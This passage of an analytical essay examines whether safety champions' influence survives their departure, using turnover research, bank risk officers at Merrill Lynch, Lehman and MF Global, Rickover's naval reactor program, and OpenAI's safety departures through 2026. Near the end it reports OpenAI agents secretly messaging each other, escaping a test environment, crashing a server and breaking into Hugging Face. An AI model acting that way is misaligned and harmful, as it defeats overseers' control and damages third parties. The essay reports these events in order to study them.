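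Counting output also leaves out some of what champions do. A researcher who persuades a company to abandon a dangerous project reduces the company's output. By the measures in these studies, their colleagues might look more productive after the researcher leaves.

### Connections, and colleagues who follow

Some employees matter because they connect people who would otherwise rarely talk. In *Turnover, social capital losses, and performance* (2005), Jason Shaw and colleagues examined what happens when such employees leave. According to the University of Arkansas' *Attention CEOs*, they analyzed the social networks of staff at 38 restaurants in an international chain. They asked whether lost connections could explain differences in the restaurants' performance after accounting for how many people left and how good those people were at their own jobs.

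Lost connections did help explain the differences. Performance declined most clearly in restaurants where few people left overall, perhaps because staff have fewer lasting relationships to lose where turnover is constant. Similarly, a champion's departure may do more damage in a stable company than in one that reorganizes every few months, where many of the champion's connections have already gone.

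The restaurant study is weaker evidence than the studies of deaths, because trouble at a restaurant could cause both the departures and the poor performance. Well-connected staff may hear about problems early and leave before others do. The economist Albert Hirschman also argued that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave.

A written role may help a newcomer replace some of these connections. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) describes an experiment with 109 groups of four people recruited through a university. The groups worked on a programming task and then thought of new features. In some groups, all members could message each other, while in others all messages had to go through one central member. The researchers replaced one member in 67 groups.

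Among groups where everyone could talk to everyone, those with a newcomer made about 0.7 more errors on average, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Among groups with a central member, those with a newcomer made about 1.6 fewer errors. It made almost no difference whether the newcomer took the central position or another one. People in groups with a central member sent the newcomer more messages, since they had few other routes for sharing information. When everyone could talk to everyone, members tended to ignore the newcomer.

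The difference between the two kinds of group was statistically significant, though it comes from short tasks among strangers. It suggests that a new safety officer will have an easier start if colleagues have to deal with whoever holds the post, for instance because a release needs the officer's approval. Colleagues who consulted the previous officer by choice can stop doing so. But the central member in the experiment only had to pass on information and coordinate the work, and nobody could bypass them. A product manager can often bypass a safety officer, and even a well-informed officer still has to convince colleagues.

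One departure can also lead to others. David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter's *The Snowball Effect* (1986), a study of three fast-food restaurants, found that resignations came in clusters among people with similar roles in their restaurant's communication network. An employee whose closest counterpart quits may wonder whether staying is a mistake. Clusters could also arise without that influence, if people in similar roles had the same bad manager or received the same outside offers.

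*Predicting employee turnover from communication networks* compares three explanations for who leaves. People in similar network positions may behave alike, people may follow those they talk to directly, or people on the edge of a network may drift away. After a champion leaves an AI company, the first explanation would predict departures among people with similar jobs on other teams, the second among the champion's closest contacts, and the third among those who had depended on the champion to include them. The third may also apply to champions themselves, who could become isolated long before they resign.

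In an earlier study of fast-food staff, Krackhardt and Porter found that remaining employees who had been closer to those who left became more satisfied and committed. Perhaps those who left had complained the most. If so, a safety team could become more cheerful after its most worried member resigns, without the company's models becoming any safer.

Further resignations would matter most if they included the people who made leaders reluctant to ignore the champion, because the champion's successor would lack their support.

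### Practices and successors

A safety practice can outlast the person who introduced it. Health-care researchers have studied why some programs continue after their initial funding or enthusiasm runs out. Mary Ann Scheirer's *Is Sustainability Possible?* (2005) reviewed 19 studies of health programs in the United States and Canada. Having a champion was one of five factors that seemed to help a program last. The others were room to modify the program, a good fit with the organization's mission, benefits that staff or clients could easily see, and support from other organizations.

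A program can therefore have a lot in its favor even without a champion. The review doesn't establish how often programs collapse because a champion leaves, and here too it's unclear whether the departure is a cause or an effect. A nurse who promoted a new treatment may leave because the hospital has already lost interest in it.

Of the five factors, visible benefits are probably the hardest for safety work to provide. A test has a better chance of lasting if engineers also use it to find ordinary bugs, because that gives them their own reason to keep it. A requirement in the safety framework would also help, but someone still has to care enough to write new questions, because a company can meet the requirement by running the old ones long after its models have learned to pass them.

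To replace a champion, a company may look for someone with a strong record elsewhere, but research on Wall Street analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, suggests that strong performance may not carry over to a new employer. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) reports that star analysts who changed employers performed worse immediately and for at least five years. This is evidence against a common belief, described by Groysberg (2011) in *Chasing Stars*, that an outstanding professional at Goldman Sachs can move to Morgan Stanley and do just as well. An earlier version of the 2008 paper, by Groysberg and Nanda, used data on analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

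The fall was largest for analysts who moved to weaker firms and for those who moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms did worse for only two years. Those who moved to stronger firms, or took teammates with them, showed no significant decline. These analysts got their status from a ranking that investors vote on, so the study measures reputation among clients as well as skill. This makes it more relevant to a champion's standing than a study of skill alone.

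Moving may not have caused all of the decline. Analysts become stars after unusually good years, and many would have declined even if they had stayed. This doesn't explain why analysts who brought teammates did better, but the strongest analysts may have been the ones who could persuade a new employer to hire a whole team.

An AI company should therefore expect less from a well-known outside hire than the person's record suggests, at least at first. Also hiring some of the person's former colleagues might help, because the group would already know how to work together. But they would all still have to learn which managers can delay a launch and whose objections the chief executive takes seriously. Someone inside the company may already know this, even if they are unknown outside it.

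### Room for other people

A departure can also help people whom the champion had overshadowed. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to scientific fields after 452 eminent life scientists died. It compared 3,076 narrow research areas in which these scientists had been active with 31,142 similar areas whose leading scientists hadn't died. It excluded the dead scientists' own papers, so the results show how other people responded.

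| Output in the field after a leading scientist's death | Former collaborators | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | −20.7% | +8.6% |
| Government research grants linked to papers | about −23% | about +12% |

In fields where a leading scientist had died, total publications rose by about 5% relative to the comparison group, but this estimate is uncertain. Activity was falling in both groups of fields by then, and outsiders' work fell more slowly where a leading scientist had died. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier research, and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers.

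Only 185 of the 452 deaths were clearly sudden. When a scientist had been ill for a long time, colleagues could have prepared for the death, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. But contributions from outsiders increased after both sudden and expected deaths, so preparation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the scientists while they were alive, not because the scientists controlled grants or journals. But even after a scientist died, fewer outsiders entered when close collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication. There were signs of the same pattern in fields where researchers formed a tight-knit group.

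A champion could discourage colleagues in a similar way without meaning to. If everyone leaves safety questions to a respected specialist in biological weapons, an engineer worried about cyberattacks may assume the specialist has already considered them. After the specialist leaves, the engineer may speak up. The chief executive may also start looking into safety questions herself, as she does in Aghion and Tirole's model when she has a weaker adviser.

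This is a reason to doubt that every departure makes a company less careful, but science is an unusually open field. Anyone can submit a paper, whereas an employee usually needs a manager's permission to join a release decision. The person who speaks up in meetings in the champion's place may also be a product manager who wants to launch sooner. Even in science, outsiders took about five years to publish enough extra papers to make up for those that collaborators no longer wrote, and a frontier developer could release many models in that time.

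### What a successor and a written role can replace

These findings suggest that in an AI company, written powers help most when colleagues would otherwise avoid the successor, because a rule can require them to talk. These powers do much less to make colleagues believe the successor or work well with them. The entries below are informed guesses, because they apply evidence from other fields to a safety champion.

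| Loss | What goes at once | What a successor can rebuild | What written powers replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a decision-maker | Private conversations and the benefit of the doubt | Trust, if the decision-maker stays long enough to see the successor's record | A part in formal decisions, but not the decision-maker's confidence |
| Ideas and expertise | The source of new ideas, though the effects may take years to appear | General expertise; a rare person's judgment may be irreplaceable | Money to hire experts, if the post controls a budget |
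| Knowledge built up within a team | Joint work with close collaborators | Much of it, after several projects with the same people | Very little |
| Links between groups | Informal news, introductions and early warnings | New links, faster if colleagues have to deal with the post | Reports and reviews that must pass through the post |
| Colleagues who follow | Often nothing at first, since further resignations can take months | A new team, but not its shared history | Protection from retaliation, which may persuade some people to stay |
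| Safety practices | Little, if other people already run them | The effort to update tests for new models | A duty to continue the practice, but no guarantee that it stays useful |

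## Does refilling the post restore the influence? Evidence from banks and naval reactors

Large banks employ a chief risk officer, whose job resembles that of a safety officer at an AI company. The officer tracks how much the bank has staked on each kind of investment and enforces limits, often against colleagues whose bonuses depend on those investments. Banks have had such officers for decades and publish basic facts about the post. When a bank fails, investigators can also take testimony and read internal documents. Outsiders therefore know much more about how these officers gained and lost influence than about how safety staff at AI companies did.

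### Stronger posts and smaller losses

A bank might appoint a risk officer without real power just to satisfy its supervisors. If most banks did this, the strength of the post on paper would make no difference to their losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, tested this on 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of risk management from six facts in each company's public filings:

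- whether it has a chief risk officer;
- whether that person is an executive officer;
- whether that person is among the five best-paid executives;
- the officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's;
- whether the board's risk committee has an independent director with experience in finance;
- whether that committee meets more often than the average for such committees.

Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. When a company's index rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large change, its tail risk the following year was about 13% lower. For a company with the average tail risk of 4.7%, that would be a drop to 4.1%. Companies with stronger controls in 2005 and 2006 also had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and higher profits and share returns during the crisis of 2007 and 2008.

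The title of chief risk officer can't explain these differences, because every company in the sample had such an officer by 2008, up from 40% in 1994. Rank and pay varied much more. But pay partly reflects what a board thinks of a particular person, so the index mixes formal authority with personal standing. Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to distinguish the officer's role from the board's. During the crisis, lower tail risk was associated mainly with an experienced and active risk committee, while higher profits were associated mainly with a well-paid officer. A strong officer may therefore need directors who understand the warnings.

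It's less clear how the controls helped. Companies with strong risk officers seemed at first to have bought fewer of the mortgage securities that caused the crisis, but the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest companies.

### Cautious banks or strong officers?

A bank with a cautious culture may avoid dangerous investments and also appoint a powerful risk officer, without the officer causing the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence that such differences in culture last. Companies whose shares did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker controls over the next decade, and didn't strengthen those controls any more than other companies did.

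The link between controls and tail risk remained when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of a culture that never changes. But a new chief executive could cut risk and promote the risk officer in the same year, so they also predicted each company's controls from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. A change of attitude at one bank shouldn't affect its peers' earlier reforms, and the link remained in this test too. The test could still mislead if banks of similar size changed in other ways at the same time, for instance in response to the deregulation of 1999. Ellul and Yerramilli think culture and controls both matter in practice and are very difficult to separate. Written powers probably reduce losses, but by less than a simple comparison of banks suggests.

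The pattern also held when the sample included ten investment banks and brokers, among them Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and MF Global. But the index doesn't track individual officers. At those three firms, a cautious person left or lost standing while the firm kept managing its risks through the same kinds of posts.

### Merrill Lynch, 2006–2007

Merrill Lynch was a leading maker of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). These securities pool other debts, which by 2006 were largely bonds backed by risky mortgages, and divide the income into slices. Banks treated the top slice as almost risk-free because its owners get paid first.

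Jeffrey Kronthal oversaw Merrill's mortgage and CDO business until the summer of 2006. His formal authority over the firm's holdings came from running the desks that built them, not from being a risk officer. The journalists Bethany McLean and Joe Nocera report in *All the Devils Are Here* (2010) that he tried to limit how much of its own product Merrill kept. Merrill dismissed him and promoted Osman Semerci, who had at least as much formal authority but little experience with mortgages.

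In McLean and Nocera's account, John Breit, a senior risk manager at Merrill, lost influence while still at the firm, as risk management moved further from the top and the mortgage business stopped telling him what it held. When the losses began in 2007, the chief executive, Stanley O'Neal, asked Breit for his own estimate of them, which was far higher than the mortgage business's. O'Neal evidently still trusted Breit's judgment, but he asked for it only after Merrill had bought the mortgage securities.

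According to press accounts, Merrill's holdings were in the single-digit billions of dollars when it dismissed Kronthal. HousingWire, citing the official inquiry's findings, reported that a year later Merrill had $30.4 billion in mortgage-related securities that it had not disclosed to investors, an amount that startled O'Neal. The two figures may not cover the same securities, but the increase is too large for that to explain it. In October 2007, Merrill announced write-downs of $7.9 billion.

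In *Merrill's Mal de MER* (2007), the consultant Janet Tavakoli recalled writing in an article that spring that Merrill's highly paid credit managers had "their boots on the necks of risk managers". Her account is one outsider's opinion, but she noticed the imbalance of power before most of the losses.

Merrill might have built up these holdings even if it had kept Kronthal. The insurer AIG had been taking on the risk of many top slices, but it began to withdraw from that business in spring 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that securities firms then kept a significant share of the risk themselves to continue making CDOs. Citigroup did the same, and disclosed $43 billion of exposure to top slices in November 2007. Merrill had also lost the head of its CDO sales team early in 2006 and was determined to remain the market leader. Kronthal could have refused to go along, but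 a chief executive with that goal might have overruled him. His dismissal was partly a result of the new strategy, so it can't account for all the losses that followed.

### Lehman Brothers, 2006–2007

Madelyn Antoncic had been Lehman Brothers' global head of risk management for five years when the bank moved her to a new post dealing with financial policy, RTTNews reported. The change took effect on 1 December 2007, and Chris O'Meara, the chief financial officer, took over her title. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, he became responsible for all aspects of the firm's risk profile and would monitor its trading limits and appetite for risk with the executive committee. He had worked at Lehman since 1994 and presumably had ready access to its leaders.

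Lehman's leaders had overridden their own risk controls long before that. Valukas (2010), who examined the bankruptcy for the court, told Congress that in late 2006 management decided to disregard the bank's limit on the size of any single transaction because the limit had kept it out of profitable deals. Lehman then completed dozens of transactions far above the limits for the business unit concerned. In the summer of 2007, when some executives began to worry about paying for these commitments, a senior colleague reminded them that this was why a firm has limits.

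Between December 2006 and December 2007, Lehman also raised its overall limit on how much it was prepared to lose in a year, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion. Courthouse News reported from the congressional hearing that Lehman responded to breaches of its limits by raising them. Its net assets, a measure of the size of its balance sheet, grew from about $269 billion in November 2006 to about $373 billion a year later, just before Antoncic changed jobs. They reached about $397 billion by the end of February 2008.

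Most of the growth happened while Antoncic was still head of risk and the firm had about 450 risk professionals. Moving her may have removed an obstacle, but Lehman had already found ways around it. The training company Financial Training Partners says Lehman replaced her after she resisted taking more risk, though its account gets O'Meara's first name wrong. A deliberate business decision explains the growth at least as well as the change of risk officer does. International Business Times' *As crisis grew, Lehman exceeded own risk limits* reports that Lehman's executives chose to "double down" as the mortgage market weakened, hoping to profit while competitors retreated. A successor who shared Antoncic's concerns and had her powers would still have faced those executives.

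### MF Global, 2010–2011

The best-documented succession took place at MF Global, a commodities broker. The company had lost money for three years when Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs, became chief executive in March 2010. Corzine wanted quick profits while he turned it into an investment bank. MF Global bought bonds issued by financially troubled European governments and used them as collateral for loans that lasted until the bonds matured. It could record a profit at once, and accounting rules let it take the bonds off its balance sheet. But it would still bear the loss if a government defaulted, and its lenders could demand more cash if the bonds fell in price or MF Global looked weak.

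Michael Roseman, the chief risk officer since August 2008, had strong formal powers. In his testimony to Congress, the *Statement of Michael K. Roseman* (2012), he said he led the risk department worldwide, chaired the monthly risk committee, sat on the executive management team and reported regularly to the board. He reported to the chief executive. He had also helped introduce a statement of how much risk the board would accept, with rules on who could approve what. His account and the House Financial Services Committee's *Staff Report* (2012) give the following sequence of events.

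| Date | European bonds: position or limit | Risk officer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Position under $0.5 billion | Roseman | Corzine became chief executive |
| Summer 2010 | Limit of $1 billion | Roseman | He agreed to the limit but expressed doubts |
| September 2010 | Limit of $4 billion | Roseman | The board approved it after he insisted on consulting the directors |
| November 2010 | Limit of $4.75 billion | Roseman | The board approved it despite his warnings |
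| March 2011 | Limit of $5.8 billion | Stockman | The board approved it with his support |
| June 2011 | Limit of $8.5 billion | Stockman | He gave conditional support |
| August 2011 | Net position of about $7.4 billion | Stockman | He warned the board, which stopped further purchases |

In November 2010, Roseman showed the directors what would happen if all the lenders demanded cash at the same time. Some directors thought that scenario implausible. That month, Corzine told Roseman that he would now report to the chief operating officer, an old colleague of Corzine's, instead of directly to the board. The search for a new risk officer had begun in September, and MF Global dismissed Roseman in January 2011.

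Roseman's successor, Michael Stockman, had been a risk officer at the Swiss bank UBS for more than a decade. In testimony published in *The Collapse of MF Global, Part 2* (2012), he described his responsibilities as largely the same as Roseman's. But he reported to the chief operating officer from the start and had no formal responsibility for managing liquidity risk, the danger of running out of cash, though he could still address the board. MF Global had therefore weakened the post before refilling it, so we can't tell from this case what a successor with Roseman's original powers would have achieved.

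The handover also lost information. Stockman remembered spending about an hour with Roseman in his first weeks and receiving some emails from him, though Roseman said he had helped with the transition for a month. Stockman didn't recall hearing of any specific concern about the bonds. He read the minutes of recent board meetings, which recorded that Roseman had highlighted the risks, and he took this as a sign that the directors fully understood them. A reader could learn the risks from the minutes without learning that the previous risk officer thought they had grown too large.

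In March 2011, Stockman told the board that the bonds were a "unique opportunity", but estimated that lenders could demand up to $761 million in extra cash. He changed his mind as European markets worsened. In July, he recommended hedging, or making trades that would gain if the bonds lost value. He also wrote that he opposed any further increase in the position. The directors considered hedging too expensive, but in August they stopped adding to the position and decided to let it shrink as the bonds matured. By then it was four and a half times the company's equity. MF Global filed for bankruptcy on 31 October.

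In one respect, Stockman achieved more than Roseman had, because the board stopped buying after his warning. That doesn't mean he had more standing, since falling markets had made the danger visible to everyone and the directors had less need to trust him. In October, the finance department drew up an emergency plan for a credit downgrade. One of Stockman's senior staff helped with it, but Stockman didn't see the final version while he was at the company.

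More than half of the increase had happened under Roseman. The company held less than $0.5 billion of these bonds at first, and its limit had reached $4.75 billion by the time he left. The limit rose by another $3.75 billion under Stockman. Pressure for profits explains both stages. One director, Martin Glynn, warned Stockman that he would face tremendous pressure to approve higher limits to make up for weak earnings elsewhere. Access to the board also gives a risk officer less influence when the directors are afraid of losing the chief executive. In June 2011, after the directors asked to meet without management, Corzine remarked that they could find someone else if they didn't think he was right for the job.

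Even the reason for Roseman's removal is disputed. Fox Business' *Ex-MF Global Risk Officer Says Ousted After Warnings* quotes him as testifying that his views on risk "certainly played a factor". The company told Stockman that it wanted someone with investment banking experience. Both reasons could be true. The House Financial Services Committee report draws on more than 50 interviews and 243,000 documents. But Republican staff wrote it about a former Democratic senator, and it takes some of the sequence of events from timelines that the two risk officers supplied.

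### Rickover's successors

Admiral Hyman Rickover built the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program and ran it for more than three decades. He was famously difficult and had many enemies in the Navy, but powerful friends in Congress helped him get promoted and stay on long past the normal retirement age. His influence seemed likely to end when he left. The government forced him to retire at the end of January 1982, and President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on 1 February.

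The order put much of Rickover's working arrangement in writing. Under the text published by the Reagan Library (1982), one person directs the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, as Rickover had. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and serves for eight years unless the secretaries of both departments agree to shorten or extend the term. The order also gives the director responsibility for the reactors from design to disposal, a say in who operates them, and direct access to the secretaries.

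A later president can normally revoke such an order, but Congress gave this one the force of law in 1984. Congress added the current provision to the U.S. Code last December, and it keeps the order in force "until changed by law" (*Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025). At MF Global, by contrast, the chief executive could change the risk officer's reporting line in a conversation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has no fixed term.

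The director also has a different kind of power from a bank's risk officer. Roseman and Stockman analyzed a trade that other people controlled and had to persuade them to stop. Rickover's successors run the program themselves. They need less personal standing to get their way, because a commander can't take a nuclear submarine to sea with operators who haven't qualified under the program's rules.

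Rickover left the program a set of habits as well as the written order. He had personally interviewed officers who wanted to join, and later directors continued to do so. New operators still spend months in the classroom and then train on a working reactor. Inspectors from outside the crew test how a ship's operators respond to simulated faults. Rickover had decades to establish these habits, and because of the requirement for experience, anyone qualified to succeed him had almost certainly learned them. His first successor, Admiral Kinnaird McKee, had commanded a nuclear submarine. Stockman, by contrast, came to MF Global from outside and had to work out the company's habits from board minutes and a short conversation.

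The Navy reports no reactor accident on its ships, either under Rickover or since he left in 1982. This is a good record, but it can't show that the program is still as careful. If the chance of a serious accident had doubled from 1% to 2% a year when he left, the Navy would still have had a 41% chance of going the next 44 years without one (0.98⁴⁴). Smaller failures show that careful habits need upkeep. In 2007, the Navy found that sailors on the submarine USS *Hampton* had skipped chemical checks on the reactor and falsified the records. In 2014, it expelled at least 34 sailors over a cheating ring that had operated at a training site for about seven years before someone reported it.

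The naval reactor program also had advantages that a frontier developer lacks. The Navy has no competitor that could take its customers if it delays a submarine by two months, and Congress supported the program's independence. Rickover also used his influence for purposes other than safety. Critics accused him of blocking submarine designs he disliked, and a company that preserves a champion's power may preserve such interference too.

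### Tools that others have to use

Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015), in *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?*, followed risk managers at two UK-based banks for five years. They describe how the risk managers competed for executives' attention by building personal connections with decision-makers and by "toolmaking", which means adopting, using and reworking tools such as reports and models. Unlike personal connections, tools can stay in use after a risk manager leaves. For example, if executives can't approve a loan without a risk report, they will still ask for the report when someone new prepares it.

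MF Global's rules on risk were a tool of this kind. They gave Roseman grounds to insist that Corzine consult the board in September 2010, and Corzine was still taking his requests to the board after Roseman had gone. Roseman's successor also kept estimating how much cash lenders might demand, and updated the scenarios as markets changed. The rules ensured that Corzine's requests reached the directors, but couldn't make the directors refuse them. At Lehman, executives could ignore one limit and raise another without even having to win an argument.

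Navy training is harder to bypass because people need it to do their jobs. A safety test at an AI company would be similarly hard to bypass if engineers couldn't release a model without running it. But a successor who doesn't understand why the test's designer chose a particular pass mark may keep it too long or give it up at the first complaint.

### Colleagues who revive an idea

An objection can also survive if other people take it up. Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno (2021), in *The Voice Cultivation Process*, observed a health care team with members from several professions for 31 months. The team's less powerful members raised 208 ideas with those above them, and most were rejected on the spot. But 49, almost a quarter, were later put into practice after seeming to have been rejected. Colleagues had kept these ideas alive by repeating them, developing them further, showing that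 they could work, or raising the underlying problem again.

This suggests a way to judge how much a company depends on its champion. If only the champion can explain why a test matters, the company will probably lose the argument for it when the champion leaves. If an engineer and a product manager can also explain it, either can raise it at the next meeting. They may even do it better, since colleagues tired of hearing it from the champion might listen to someone else. However, the study covers a single team whose members could return to an idea whenever they liked.

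Safety decisions often leave less time. Stockman reached a view close to Roseman's about eight months after the board had dismissed it. By then the position had roughly doubled, and the directors thought it too expensive to hedge. An AI company can add a rejected test before its next model, but it can't easily undo a release, and if it has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies. In such cases, colleagues can help only if they revive an objection before the decision becomes irreversible.

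### Successions that nobody investigates

Outsiders know about the three financial firms because they collapsed or nearly did. Lehman and MF Global went bankrupt, and Merrill agreed to sell itself to Bank of America in September 2008. No committee asks how long a handover lasted when a bank replaces a risk officer and nothing goes wrong.

Studying only the banks that failed can make refilling the post look less effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 banks replace their risk officers. At 100 of them the post loses influence, and 10 of those banks fail. At the other 900 the successor is just as influential, and 9 fail. Investigators who studied the 19 failures would find that the post had lost influence at 10 of them, or 53%. Someone who read only their reports might conclude that refilling the post usually doesn't restore its influence, although it did at 90% of the banks.

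The missing cases also include risk officers who were wrong. Some bank has probably dismissed a risk officer for blocking a sensible investment, then made the investment and profited. That officer would have no reason to testify before Congress. Testimony after a collapse may also be biased, since risk officers have good reason to remember their warnings as clear and early, and executives to remember them as vague.

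The naval program has the opposite problem, because people study it as a model of success. It also differs from the banks in so many ways that nobody can tell how much of its continuity came from the eight-year term, the training or the absence of competitors. A fairer test would start with every company that replaced its risk officer in a given year, whatever happened next, and compare how often the old and new officers got a limit lowered or a deal stopped. Banks record such decisions but seldom show the records to outsiders unless a court or legislature requires it.

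## What happened when safety leaders left AI companies and their posts were refilled?

Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI lost or reassigned a senior safety leader, or closed a safety team, about ten times. Most of these cases make it hard to judge whether a successor regains the influence of the person who left, because OpenAI seldom passed on a post unchanged. It closed some teams, divided up the work of others and put one post under a new boss, so the powers of the post usually changed along with the person.

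### Superalignment, May 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the safety researcher Jan Leike. Few employees had more standing than Sutskever until November 2023, when he and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to quit, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. He announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned soon afterwards. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024).

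Their team had also been short of computing power. OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later found that the team got only about 1% to 2%, and on the oldest hardware. Even if the promised fifth was divided evenly, at 5% a year, the team got less than that. However, the percentages may refer to different totals, because OpenAI kept adding computing power.

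The shortage arose while both leaders were still in their posts, so their departures can't have caused it. Sutskever had probably lost most of his influence six months before he left.

The people who took over already had standing at OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, became chief scientist, and John Schulman, another co-founder, took on Leike's responsibilities. But OpenAI dissolved the team, and Schulman left for Anthropic in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He thought those who left were "individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures. A shared cause could explain this cluster of departures, as with the restaurant staff Krackhardt and Porter studied.

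Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and couldn't speak for everyone who had left. He also said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Goldman notes that prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun think the danger from AGI is overhyped. If they are right, a company loses little protection when half of these specialists leave.

### An adviser without a successor

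Obsolete reported that when Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024, after more than six years at OpenAI, the company disbanded his AGI readiness team and moved its work into other departments. OpenAI doesn't appear to have named another adviser in his place.

The practices that Brundage's teams had started did better. OpenAI kept publishing system cards, but with lapses. In early 2025 it released its deep research tool weeks before the safety report, and in April it released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. Nobody can tell whether Brundage would have prevented either lapse. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The practice therefore no longer depends on someone inside the company wanting it, though no law requires a company to keep an adviser who tells the board that the company isn't ready.

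### The heads of Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could contribute to catastrophes such as biological attacks. Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, ran the team from late 2023 until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power.

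His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post after about eight months to do hands-on work on health care, and later led recruiting. OpenAI then had no permanent head of Preparedness for most of a year. In December 2025 it advertised the job with a base salary of $550,000 plus shares, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and by the end of July had moved him to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

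The three heads stayed about seven months on average. Roseman was MF Global's risk officer for more than two years, and each of Admiral Rickover's successors normally serves eight. Gibbons and Henderson argue that two sides need time to work out what an informal promise covers. A head who stays seven months may go through only a few major releases with the chief executive.

OpenAI became less strict in one respect around the time Candela left. In April 2025 it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update online but criticized the company for quietly dropping a promise to test models it had specially trained to do better in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Such tests help show what a determined attacker could get out of a model.

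Three months later, while it still had no permanent head of Preparedness, OpenAI for the first time treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as having High capability in biology. It had no definitive proof that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but it switched on the safeguards as a precaution. By then the company had put its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. A committee can evidently apply a written threshold without a head of Preparedness. Someone with Madry's reported influence might have pushed for more than the framework required, but the public record doesn't show whether he had done so before.

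The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its whole preparedness team at the end of July as part of what the company called "streamlining". Dent (2026) also quotes that word in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes this denial and adds that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story.

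In both accounts, senior people in existing teams look after separate risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team that brings the results together. OpenAI could settle this by naming the team's members and its head, but it hasn't.

### A merger, a breakout and a slowdown

Preparedness was part of a larger organization, Safety Systems, which Johannes Heidecke had led since 2024. He had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021. In July 2026 he left, and the company merged safety with research. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Mia Glaese received the new title of vice president of research and safety, and Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo that WIRED obtained. He wrote that safety work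 had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals.

Less than two weeks after the news of Heidecke's exit, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The trouble had started under the old structure. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages since 12 May. The campaign also reports that on 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that they didn't need to stop it, and that on 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

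In August, after the merger and the reported breakup of Preparedness, OpenAI announced its pause in training over Astra's cyberattack ability. Going by the dates alone, one would conclude that the company became more careful after it lost its head of safety.

The attack on Hugging Face is a more likely reason. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement, House Democrats had written to OpenAI demanding answers, and OpenAI was preparing to go public. OpenAI had also committed to a halt at the Critical level. A persuasive safety champion may still have played a part, though neither explanation requires one. In August the company knew only that Astra might be Critical, and somebody may have had to argue for acting before the tests were conclusive. OpenAI hasn't disclosed who made the decision.

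The slowdown sacrificed two weeks of training, and the new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that overhead applied to an entire training run, a 100-day run would take 120 days on the same chips. Most of the concessions that OpenAI's researchers have won in public, such as support for state bills, required much smaller sacrifices.

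Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for the pause but objects to the order of events. The framework called for an update before any model became Critical, so that the safeguards would exist in advance. Staff devised them only after the breakout, and OpenAI restarted its largest run without publishing the update. In late September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described its guidelines as early. If OpenAI makes them binding, a future head of safety will not have to argue for this requirement again.

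### Is safety weaker inside a research team?

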